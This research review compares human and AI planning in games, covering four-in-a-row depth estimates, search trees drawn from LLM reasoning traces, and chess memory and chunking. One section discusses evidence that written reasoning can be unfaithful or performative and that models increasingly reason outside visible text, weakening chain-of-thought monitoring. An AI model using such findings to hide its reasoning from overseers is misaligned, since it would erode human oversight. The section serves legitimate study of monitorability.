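The Intuitive Gamer predicted people's moves best. On a typical move, it gave the person's choice about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, which was only a little better than random choice. The main exceptions were tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, models that searched deeper did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer, perhaps because fewer moves were left to consider.

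Another 238 people judged how each game was likely to end without playing it. Their answers fitted a model that simulates about six quick games, looking one ply ahead at each move. Collins and colleagues varied the depth separately, and deeper search made the fit worse. The comparison of moves alone doesn't isolate search in this way, because the Expert Gamer differs from the Intuitive Gamer in its heuristic function as well as its depth.

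The two studies are compatible if people start with shallow search and deepen it once they know what to look for. Even the first session of the four-in-a-row experiment included half an hour of play. But the gap between one ply and four or more probably also reflects differences between the models. A depth of five in one model can't be compared directly with a depth of one in another.

### Richer features or deeper search?

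The model can account for a move only through the features it has. Suppose a player has learned to recognise an arrangement in which one move makes a threat and also prepares a double threat. The opponent must block, the player makes the double threat, the opponent blocks one side, and the player completes the other, so the win takes five plies. A player who knows the arrangement can choose the first move on sight. The model counts pairs and threes but has no feature for the combination, so it has to search to find the win. If the player makes many such moves, fitting the model to them may lower the estimated stopping probability, and the player's pattern recognition would then be recorded as planning depth.

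Van Opheusden and colleagues tested this objection by removing features from the model and checking whether the estimate of depth changed to compensate. They found no such effect for the features they tested. They also repeated the analysis with alternative models, including one with an extra feature for certain three-piece patterns. Stronger players had greater planning depth in every version that allowed the comparison. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one choice of features, but they cover only features that the researchers thought of. They concede that further features are "theoretically impossible to rule out", but say they have no evidence that adding any would change the main result.

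Van Opheusden and colleagues did not run a useful check called parameter recovery, in which researchers generate moves from a model with known settings and see whether the fit returns those settings. They judged that it would take too much computation. Instead, they showed that repeated fits and successive sessions gave similar estimates for the same person. This makes the measure reliable, but it does not rule out estimates that are consistently wrong.

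People's moves also appear to contain patterns that the model misses. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained networks on about 9.8 million games from the mobile app. Each network assigned a probability to each square on the board in a single pass, with no explicit search. The best one gave people's moves about 1.35 times the probability that the planning model did. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma used the disagreements to propose improvements to the model, including an opening bias and new features. A version that changed the weight given to defence closed about a tenth of the gap.

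This shows that a good prediction of someone's moves is weak evidence about how they chose them. It does not show that people play without searching, since a network can learn to imitate the results of a search, as the one trained on Stockfish's estimates did. It does give concrete grounds for the worry about missing features, although nobody has shown that those features account for the growth in depth.

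In the reconstruction experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues showed people a position for ten seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Nineteen had completed the five practice sessions and 19 had never played. The practised group made fewer errors overall and were especially good at rebuilding patterns that matter in the game. In one position, 84.2% of them correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row, compared with 42.1% of the newcomers. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice sharpens perception of these features, which lets people evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. If so, better pattern recognition causes deeper planning, and it makes less sense to divide the improvement between them.

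Gobet and Waters (2023), in their commentary *Searching for answers*, accept that players in the study searched deeper as their skill improved, but describe the game as "relatively simple", which limits how far the result extends to chess. After a few hours, laboratory players had little left to learn about which features matter, whereas a chess master has spent years learning patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues also expect knowledge of features to play a larger part in chess. Their split of the 90 Elo points is therefore weak evidence of how much of a chess master's strength comes from search.

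Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, still regard it as robust evidence that planning depth grows with expertise. They also explain in their review that such inferences are difficult because planning can't be observed. Researchers mostly fit models to choices, and different processes can lead to the same choices. In a widely used task with two successive decisions, researchers can mistake sophisticated habits for planning. They can also mistake planning for habit when a person plans with a wrong idea of the task. A person who has stored predictions about which states tend to follow the present one could also respond to a change in rewards without searching a tree.

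### Fitting the model to an artificial agent

Researchers can collect as many moves as they want from an artificial agent, including in positions chosen because models with and without search predict different moves there, but it is harder to know which features the agent uses. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero agents on four-in-a-row. The best eight were rated about 90 Elo points above the strongest human player, but AlphaZero missed the win in 45% of 92 puzzles where it could force one within five moves. Using probes, they found information about three-in-a-row inside the network but not about two-in-a-row. Adding two-in-a-row features improved its puzzle accuracy by 13%.

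A model built on human features could misjudge how an AI agent evaluates positions and, as a result, estimate its planning depth wrongly. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest looking for better features inside trained networks. A researcher would then have to show that search still improves the model's predictions after those features are added, and that a flexible model without search cannot predict equally well.

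The method would also need testing on programs whose search depth is known. If a researcher makes a program search deeper, the estimated depth should rise. Even a method that passed this test couldn't identify the process from moves alone, because it would estimate the same planning depth for a program that searches and for a lookup table of that program's moves.

Separating planning from pattern recognition requires evidence of how a move was chosen, such as eye movements and thinking times in people. Thinking time won't help with a network that does the same amount of computation for every move. Language models that write out their reasoning provide another source of evidence. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses this written reasoning to study how the models play the same game.

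## Can a language model's written reasoning be read like a master's spoken thoughts?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before giving its answer. In a game, it often reads like a think-aloud protocol, with candidate moves, likely replies and returns to moves the model had set aside. Researchers can turn it into a search tree, much as Gobet did with an expert's spoken thoughts. Chen, Li and colleagues did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (May 2026) and found that models wrote out lines several plies long but chose moves as if they had looked only one ply ahead. Look-ahead in a trace is therefore not enough to show that a model planned its move. But researchers can run tests on a trace that aren't possible with a think-aloud protocol.

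### How a trace differs from a protocol

Losing half of de Groot's transcript of Euwe's spoken thoughts would not have changed Euwe's move. A language model's written reasoning, however, is part of the process that produces its answer, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and everything it has written so far is an input to the next token. Researchers can cut a paragraph from the reasoning, give the model the rest and see whether the answer changes. They can also restart the model from any sentence as often as they like, which nobody can do with a grandmaster.

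A reasoning trace is still a partial report, because most of the computation the network does for each token never appears in the text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. If the answer hardly changes when researchers alter the trace, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

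### A tournament between language models

Chen and colleagues had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row, the game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated people's planning depth. Chess and Go are so common in training data that models might play them from memory. Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning. The other 14, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, gave 9,696 complete traces. (The count of 14 includes GPT-OSS-120B twice, at two settings for reasoning effort.)

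GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree, with instructions to include only moves explicitly considered in the trace. As a check, a person did the same by hand for 140 traces. The two versions agreed on maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and on the entire tree in 75%. Where they differed, it was typically by a single node.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48, and a model averaging 1.00 lists moves without considering any replies. Models with larger trees won more often. When Chen and colleagues used breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth together to predict win rates, breadth predicted them and depth did not detectably improve the prediction. This is weak evidence that depth made no difference, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

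The medium- and high-effort versions of GPT-OSS-120B allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same weights and training. At high effort, the model wrote larger trees and won more games. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that more search improves play. The result does show that more reasoning helps, but a longer trace also gives the model more chances to read the board correctly, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of search.

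### Does the move follow from the tree?

If a model plans, the values of the later positions in its tree should affect its choice. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing rules for passing values back up the tree. All the rules used the same kind of heuristic function, a weighted count of features such as three in a row, with the weights fitted to each model's moves.

- **The full-tree rule** is minimax. It applies h where each line ends and passes the values back up.
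- **The myopic rule** applies h to the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
- **The discounted rule** mixes the two. The value of a position is (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the value passed back from the positions below it. The myopic rule is the case γ = 0, and the full-tree rule is the case γ = 1.

Suppose a trace lists three moves and two replies to each, with the invented scores below. The highest value under each rule is in bold.

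| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the replies | Myopic value | Discounted value (γ = 0.5) | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 6 | **5** | 0.5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 1 and 4 | 3 | **2** | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | **2** |

The rules favour three different moves. To allow for some randomness, each rule makes the probability of a move proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it 0.2%. If the model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule, and the fit adds up such evidence over all turns.

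The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people.

Chen and colleagues checked that their method could tell the two rules apart. They generated artificial moves from each rule and refitted both. For 12 of the 13 models, the rule that had generated the moves fitted them better, whichever rule it was. They also replaced the features taken from the human study with general counts of the pieces on every line of four squares, and the myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule. But γ was 0.21 and 0.23 for two models and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call these values small,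 but 0.44 would change the choice from A to B in the example. The deeper positions may have had some influence on some models' moves.

Another reason for caution about the myopic result is that the heuristic function already counts the opponent's threats. If a model finds that the opponent could win next turn and blocks, it has looked two plies ahead, but the myopic rule can predict the same move from the opponent's three in a row. A short search could therefore be mistaken for pattern recognition, which is the reverse of the worry in the human study.

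The other is that the written trees are incomplete. If a trace gives replies only to the most promising move, the full-tree rule scores that move after the opponent's best reply but scores the other moves before any reply. This may count against the moves that the model examined most carefully. A sensible planner would allow for the missing replies, but none of the rules does.

### Deleting parts of the trace

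Fitting rules to moves can't show what caused the moves, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers always removed the paragraphs that announced the decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it. They then gave each model the rest of its trace and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

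| What the researchers did | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restored paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also restored paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the announcement of the decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. Removing the chosen branch had a large effect, which shows that the models were using what they had written. But they often played the same move even without any of their analysis of it. They may have found it again from the rest of the trace or not needed the text.

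Restoring only the shallowest paragraphs brought the rate below 5%, and restoring more made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strongest, which the model reached after working through the replies. Deleting the replies afterwards leaves that verdict in place. A better test would delete the deeper analysis and have the model write the rest of the trace again.

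Other studies have also found problems with deletion. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that intervening on a single important step had little effect, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, in which researchers have the model continue many times from the same point and compare the outcomes.

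Under the four criteria for planning, the traces clearly represent future positions and often evaluate them. There is good evidence that the choice of move depends on what the model writes about the candidates, but little evidence that it depends on the positions further ahead.

### Other games and newer models

Chen and colleagues studied one small game, and their comparison with people is weaker than their comparison between rules. They contrast the language models' 1.78 plies with the four to six plies that van Opheusden and colleagues found for people. But the first figure counts moves in the language models' text, while the second was estimated by fitting a model to people's moves. A fairer comparison would use think-aloud protocols from people playing four-in-a-row.

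Developers have also released stronger models since the tournament. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones in August 2026, including Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on Go problems in which the player must save or kill a group of stones. They ran 600 problems in two versions, one that listed four possible first moves and one that left the choice open. They also extracted search trees from the models' reasoning traces, or from summaries where a developer didn't release the full text.

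Search depth again had little to do with success. On the easy problems with an open choice, Kimi-K2.5 found the right first move 27.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B 15.8%, although Qwen's trees were slightly deeper. The more successful models proposed the right move earlier and spent more of their text on it. Bai and colleagues interpret this as better organised search. The result is also consistent with pattern recognition, since a model that favours the right move from the start will write more about it. De Groot's grandmasters likewise differed from his experts more in which moves they examined than in how far ahead they calculated.

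Gemini-3.1-Pro did much better than the other language models, scoring 65% on the easy open problems and 19% on the hard ones. KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with tree search, scored 49% and 43% when limited to 200 steps of search per problem. Solutions to the hard problems run about twice as deep as those to the medium problems, so Gemini's larger drop suggests that newer models still have trouble with long lines. But the trees can't show whether the models' answers depend on the deeper moves they write down, and nobody appears to have repeated the deletion experiment on these models.

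Training may help explain why written search is broad and shallow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed the search traces of models with 20 million and 50 million parameters during reinforcement learning. The search trees grew wider while their maximum depth stayed roughly the same, and the models still struggled with lines that required deeper search. These models are small, so the pattern may not hold for large ones.

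### When does a trace reflect the reasoning behind an answer?

Outside games, whether a model's written reasoning can be read this way depends heavily on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. They also had another language model read the text so far and identify which answer it had reached, if any. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the other model could identify it from the text. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning written in between performative.

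On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity became informative at about the same rate, as one would expect if the model needed the written steps. A larger gap between the two remained for GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe showed large shifts in the model's answer, so these passages probably reflected real changes in its reasoning.

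Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models from several families often settled on an answer in a single step, well before the end of the trace, and that the later steps did not change the probability of that answer. This resembles the proof phase in de Groot's protocols.

A language model sometimes makes a decision before it writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. In some cases, a probe of the model's internal activity could predict the decision before the writing began. Altering the relevant activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. Keres may also have chosen his move in position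 A before he voiced his reasoning, but de Groot had no way to intervene and find out.

Das and Dube (2026) got a different result with a repeated game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, they had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, which the model had to work out. After each sentence of the trace, the researchers measured which strategy the model rated most likely and which move it would make. The model's estimate of the opponent's strategy tended to change before its choice of move did, and that choice typically settled only 98% of the way through the trace. The model therefore seems to have chosen its move during the written reasoning.

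Even when some of a trace matters, it's hard to tell which part from reading it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and counted how often they reached the same final answer. One solution contained two similar sentences about a possible error. The first made no difference to the outcome, but the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign in a coordinate. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible. A person looking for the moment of decision in a trace would probably have the same difficulty.

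A correct answer doesn't show that the trace is valid either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems similar to those in training, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. The models may still have done useful reasoning, but any such reasoning wasn't in the text.

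### Reasoning that is not written down

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Further progress is likely to strengthen this trend. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect.

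Even a model that writes a lot may leave out something important. Das and Dube used a method that translates a network's internal activity into the words it is closest to producing. In one round, they found the word "exploit" in the early layers 605 tokens before it appeared in the written reasoning.

De Groot's caution about what think-aloud protocols leave out therefore also applies to a language model's reasoning trace. If the model gives a strong move with no written analysis, it may have recognised the position or searched ahead internally, and we can't tell which from the trace.

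## What patterns do masters remember, and how do patterns lead to moves?

Psychologists have studied pattern recognition mostly through memory, because players reveal little about it when they think aloud. They show a player a chess position for a few seconds and ask the player to rebuild it on an empty board. Strong players do this far better than weak ones, which is good evidence that they know a great many patterns. It is weaker evidence about how they choose moves, because a player could remember a position perfectly and still have to calculate what to play.

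### The recall test

In 1927, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik gave chess masters and people who didn't play chess one minute to memorise a composed chess problem. The masters remembered more of it, but they had no advantage in tests unrelated to chess, which suggests that they did not simply have better memories.

De Groot cut the viewing time to between 2 and 15 seconds and used positions from master games that the players did not know. His grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, as Gobet (1998) recounts in *Expert Memory*, while his weakest player, at about class A level, placed barely 50%. Even 50% may involve little memory of the particular board, since de Groot later pointed out that a person could get more than 44% right just by setting up an average position from master play.

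Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a class A player and a beginner. They took real positions from books and magazines and made random ones by shuffling the pieces around the board. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it with no time limit. The table shows roughly how many pieces each player placed correctly after the first look.

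| Type of position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegames, 24 to 26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgames, 12 to 15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middlegames | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master remembered four times as many pieces as the beginner in positions from real middlegames but had no advantage in random positions. A better general memory should have helped with both.

The master scored lower than de Groot's best players and complained that it was hard to get the "sense" of positions in the middle of an exchange. Chase and Simon then tried nine new positions that were not in the middle of an exchange, and the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. The master recognised the games that four of the nine came from, always within a second, but remembered those positions hardly any better than the other five (83% against 79%). This suggests that the patterns that help recall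 are mostly smaller than a whole remembered game.

Players find these patterns very quickly. In a later experiment that Gobet describes, masters placed about 70% of the pieces after seeing a position for one second, which leaves almost no time to calculate.

### Finding the edges of a chunk

Chase and Simon thought that players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks. On this view, someone who remembers 20 pieces may be remembering five chunks of four. To test this, they needed a way to tell where one chunk ended and the next began.

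Chase and Simon used a copying task, in which the player could glance at the original position on a second board as often as necessary. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. When they looked back at the original before placing the next piece, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks.

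They then checked whether the boundary matched the chess relations between pieces. For each pair of pieces placed in succession, they recorded whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they had the same colour or were the same type of piece. Two pieces picked at random from a position have none of these relations 32% of the time. In the memory task, the figure was 3% for pieces placed within two seconds of each other and 26% for pieces with a longer pause between them. In the copying task, the figures were 3% and 20%. Pieces within a chunk were therefore almost always related, while pieces separated by a long pause were related only a little more often than chance.

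The master's chunks were larger, at least at first. The first chunk recalled from a middlegame averaged 3.8 pieces for the master, 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon had not expected this, because if everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks, better players should recall bigger chunks, not more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have linked some chunks together, or worked out where some pieces ought to stand without remembering them.

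Most of the master's chunks were common chess patterns. Of the 77 chunks with at least two pieces, 60 contained pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. A few chunks were closer to a plan of action. Chase and Simon identified the 18 strongest attacks in the positions, and in 11 of these the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk.

### A small advantage in random positions

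Textbooks concluded from this study that experts lose their advantage when the material is random, though three players were too few to support such a general claim. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that showed players random positions for three to ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about twice in a thousand times.

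The advantage in random positions is small. For every 400 Elo points, players remember about one more piece in random positions and about five more in positions from games. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small effect on their own. In a meta-analysis, *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2017) found that experts outside chess also have an advantage with random material from their own field.

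Gobet and Simon argue that stronger players remember random positions better because shuffling the pieces sometimes produces familiar patterns by accident, and players who know more patterns spot more of them. In their computer simulations, a program that had learned more chunks from real games also remembered more of the random positions. They found no sign that strong players were just guessing more, since masters put slightly fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

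The result is hard to explain with theories in which experts remember what a position means as a whole, because a random position has no such meaning. But it does not show that masters rely on chunks, because they also know the board itself better. For example, they are better than novices at saying whether a square such as e4 is white or black, and this knowledge could help them keep track of oddly placed pieces.

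### Chunks that grow into templates

Chase and Simon's chunking theory explains recall in three steps. First, the player's perceptual system runs a series of quick tests on features of the board, such as which piece stands on a given square, until it finds a matching chunk in long-term memory. A label for that chunk then goes into short-term memory, which holds about seven labels. Finally, the player rebuilds the position by using each label to retrieve all the pieces in its chunk.

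According to the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a player who sees a board for five seconds has to rely on chunks learned earlier. Simon and Gilmartin estimated from simulations that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, which would help explain why becoming a master takes about a decade.

The slow learning rate led the theory to a prediction that experiments contradicted. If five seconds is too short to store anything new in long-term memory, the whole position must be in short-term memory, and distracting the player should erase it. In 1976 Charness made players do other tasks for 30 seconds before rebuilding a position. Their scores fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position did not lower them significantly. Masters can also look at four or five boards in a row, for five seconds each, and then rebuild them all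 with some accuracy. One player whom Gobet and Simon trained in a memory technique managed nine boards, shown for eight seconds each, and replaced as many as 160 pieces.

Dennis Holding raised the slow learning rate as an objection and added that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to carry the kind of knowledge masters display. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, accepted both points. They attributed the small chunks partly to the use of physical pieces. A player can hold only so many in one hand, and the pause to reach for more looks like a boundary between chunks. When they repeated the study on a computer in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), the chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

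Any particular arrangement of 15 pieces is rare, so a player who relied on chunks that large would need a very large stock of them to recognise one in most games. Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996, addresses this problem by suggesting that a chunk a player meets often can develop into a template, with a fixed core and slots for details that change from game to game. Filling a slot takes about a second, compared with about eight seconds to learn a new chunk.

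A player who has studied positions with an isolated pawn in the centre might have a template for them. Its core might contain that pawn, the castled king and the pawns in front of the king. One slot might record where the bishop stands in the current position. The template can also include a plan, such as putting a knight on the square in front of the isolated pawn. To remember five boards, the player needs to remember only one template per board and the contents of its slots.

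Templates fit the recall data better than the original chunks, but Gobet and Simon designed them partly to explain results that were already known. The number of chunks masters store is also uncertain. Holding argued that players need far fewer than 50,000 if the same chunk can represent a group of pieces anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with mirror images of real positions, which move the pieces to different squares but keep the relations between them. Players recalled the mirrored positions less well, so chunks seem to belong to particular squares. Gobet and Simon therefore kept the estimate of 50,000, though they have elsewhere proposed as many as 300,000. *Chunks in expert memory* gives evidence that short-term memory holds fewer than four chunks, while the original theory allowed seven.

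Lane and Chang (2018), in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, found that players who know more about chess recall positions better than others with similar experience. They take this as evidence that recall depends on concepts as well as patterns. But templates can contain plans and other concepts, so the finding may also be compatible with template theory. This makes the two explanations hard to separate.

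### From a pattern to a move

In the opening, a player who remembers a position can also remember the move to play. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known opening lines to see how long players stayed within them. Stronger players followed the known lines for longer. With some assumptions about how often the lines branch, they estimated that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Other people worked these moves out over decades, so a master can play the first part of a game very well without looking ahead.

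Later in the game, players usually reach positions they haven't memorised. Chase and Simon proposed that chunks then work as the first half of a rule, in which recognising the pattern brings a suitable move to mind. In their account, the player first imagines the move on the board in the "mind's eye" and sees new patterns in the resulting position. "These patterns in turn will suggest new moves, and the search continues," they wrote.

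Gobet turned this idea into a computer model called SEARCH, described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). At each position in its imagined tree, SEARCH looks for familiar patterns and takes candidate moves from them, much as AlphaZero's policy network proposes moves during a search. SEARCH's imagined board becomes less clear as the search goes on, a human-like limitation that AlphaZero doesn't have.

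Templates let a player quickly store information about an imagined position, fill in details that have faded, and think about types of positions as well as individual moves.

In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet reports that with 150,000 chunks, a number meant to approximate a grandmaster, the model gets 62% of its moves from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These figures describe the program's behavior and aren't measurements of what grandmasters do. Even in the program, a template move is only a candidate, which may be the first move of a long line the program searches or a reply several plies into one.

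The model also predicts how search depth changes with skill. Patterns can lengthen a search by suggesting moves and shorten it by letting the player judge positions at sight. In the simulations, the net result is that mean depth follows a power function of skill:

D = a × Nᵇ

Here D is the mean depth, N is the number of chunks, and a and b are constants, with b between 0 and 1. Depth keeps rising as a player learns more chunks, but each new chunk adds less than the one before. As an invented example, suppose b is 0.2 and a player with 1,000 chunks looks 3 plies ahead on average. Learning another 9,000 chunks adds about 1.8 plies, but the 9,000 after that add only about 0.7.

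Gobet considers this consistent with the data from players who thought aloud, although mean depth in his Swiss sample rose with rating and did not clearly level off. This rise can still fit the model if each step up the rating scale requires more new chunks than the last, which is plausible. But estimates of how many chunks a master has differ by a factor of thirty, so the prediction is hard to test precisely.

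### Holding's case for search and general knowledge

Holding thought this account emphasized the wrong things. *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making* (Gobet, 2004) summarizes his view as being that skill depends mainly on the ability to plan ahead by search. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), strong players search more and better, judge the positions at the end of their lines more accurately, and know more about chess.

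The knowledge in SEEK is mostly general. It includes principles for evaluating a position and for deciding when to stop searching a line, and players store much of it in words. A master remembers the gist of a new position as a combination of common themes or a variation on a standard type, and doesn't need to recognise specific groups of pieces on specific squares to do so.

Holding also doubted that chunks could produce good moves. Most of the chunks that Chase and Simon found consisted largely of pawns, and he argued that pawn structures don't suggest many moves. Gobet and Simon replied that whole books explain how to play particular pawn structures, including where to put the other pieces. They seem to be right, though a player who has an idea of where a knight belongs must still decide whether to move it there now.

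The best-known evidence for Holding's view is an experiment he published with Reynolds in 1982. Players ranging from novices to experts saw semi-random positions, in which familiar patterns should help little. They viewed each position for a few seconds and tried to recall it, then searched for the best move. Stronger players did not recall the positions any better, but they were better at finding good moves.

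The experiment is good evidence against the simplest pattern theory, that skill consists only of recognising the position on the board. If that were true, stronger players should have lost their advantage in both tasks. Something else helped them, and search and evaluation are obvious candidates.

It is less damaging to the theory that Chase and Simon actually held. Gobet and Simon point out that players keep recognising patterns during the search, so a memory test on the starting position misses most of the patterns they might use. After a few sensible moves, even a strange position may contain a familiar attack. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Whenever a strong player finds a good move in an unfamiliar position, a defender of the theory can say the helpful patterns appeared later in the line, and a memory test on the first position can't rule this out.

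The experiment's recall result is also open to doubt. In 1987 Lories gave players a full minute with the same semi-random positions, and stronger players remembered more. Holding and Reynolds may have found no difference partly because a few seconds was too little time for anyone to take in much.

Nobody has tested SEEK in a comparable way. Holding described it in words and didn't specify how players find the right piece of general knowledge within seconds, so nobody has been able to turn it into a working model. Gobet and Simon regard this as a decisive weakness. It is a reason to prefer their theory as an explanation of memory, but SEEK could still be right about how much search matters.

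### Does remembering a pattern mean using it?

Recall and playing strength are correlated even among beginners. PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study in which beginners rebuilt 40 board positions from memory. They remembered real positions better than nonsense ones, and those with higher estimated ratings remembered the real ones best. But these correlations don't establish that pattern recognition drives skill, as the headline claims. Beginners with higher ratings also did better on a test of visual working memory, which could help with both chess and recall. Playing more chess could also improve recall and calculation separately.

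A recall test has much the same limitation as a probe on a neural network. It can show that a player holds information about a configuration of pieces, but not that the information affects the move. Someone who has stored a castled king as a chunk may use it to choose a move at once, use it to judge a position ten plies ahead, or ignore it, and their recall score would be the same in each case.

Better evidence comes from comparing the same players in positions they know well and positions they don't. Chassy and Gobet describe a study by Bilalić and colleagues of players who specialise in particular openings. The players were better at recalling positions and solving problems when the positions came from their own openings. The difference was about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 Elo points, so a grandmaster outside their speciality performed like a master. A player's general ability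 to calculate should be about the same in both cases, so familiarity with the positions must have contributed to the moves. The comparison doesn't show whether the familiar patterns suggested a move directly or made the search more accurate.

Gobet has suggested experiments that give players additional knowledge and then measure what changes. If players learned new patterns and immediately found better moves without searching more, that would be strong evidence that patterns can replace search. If they also began to search deeper, the patterns would be helping them plan.

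## Do unfamiliar positions and changed rules reveal whether an AI plans?

When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces on the board, their master remembered no more than a beginner. A similar test for AI removes the familiar patterns and measures how well the system still plays. Such tests show how much a system depends on familiarity, but they are weaker evidence about whether it plans, because a planner can fail by misreading the board and a system that doesn't look ahead can succeed if its patterns generalise. Changing the goal is a better test of planning, though few researchers have tried it.

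Recall is a poor test for a machine. A language model usually receives the position as a line of text, and it can copy that line back whether the pieces come from a grandmaster game or a random shuffle. Researchers therefore ask the model to choose a move, as Holding and Reynolds did with people.

### Familiar, intermediate and random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared moves in three sets of 500 positions:

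- **Familiar positions** each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, so the models' training data very probably covers them.
- **Intermediate positions** come from playing ten random moves for each side from the start of the game. None of them appears in the database.
- **Random positions** have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table below shows how often each model's move was illegal. The researchers collected GPT-5's moves in September and October 2025 and the other two models' moves in March 2026. The GPT-5 figures are for moves written as a start and an end square, and the others are for moves in standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern with both notations.

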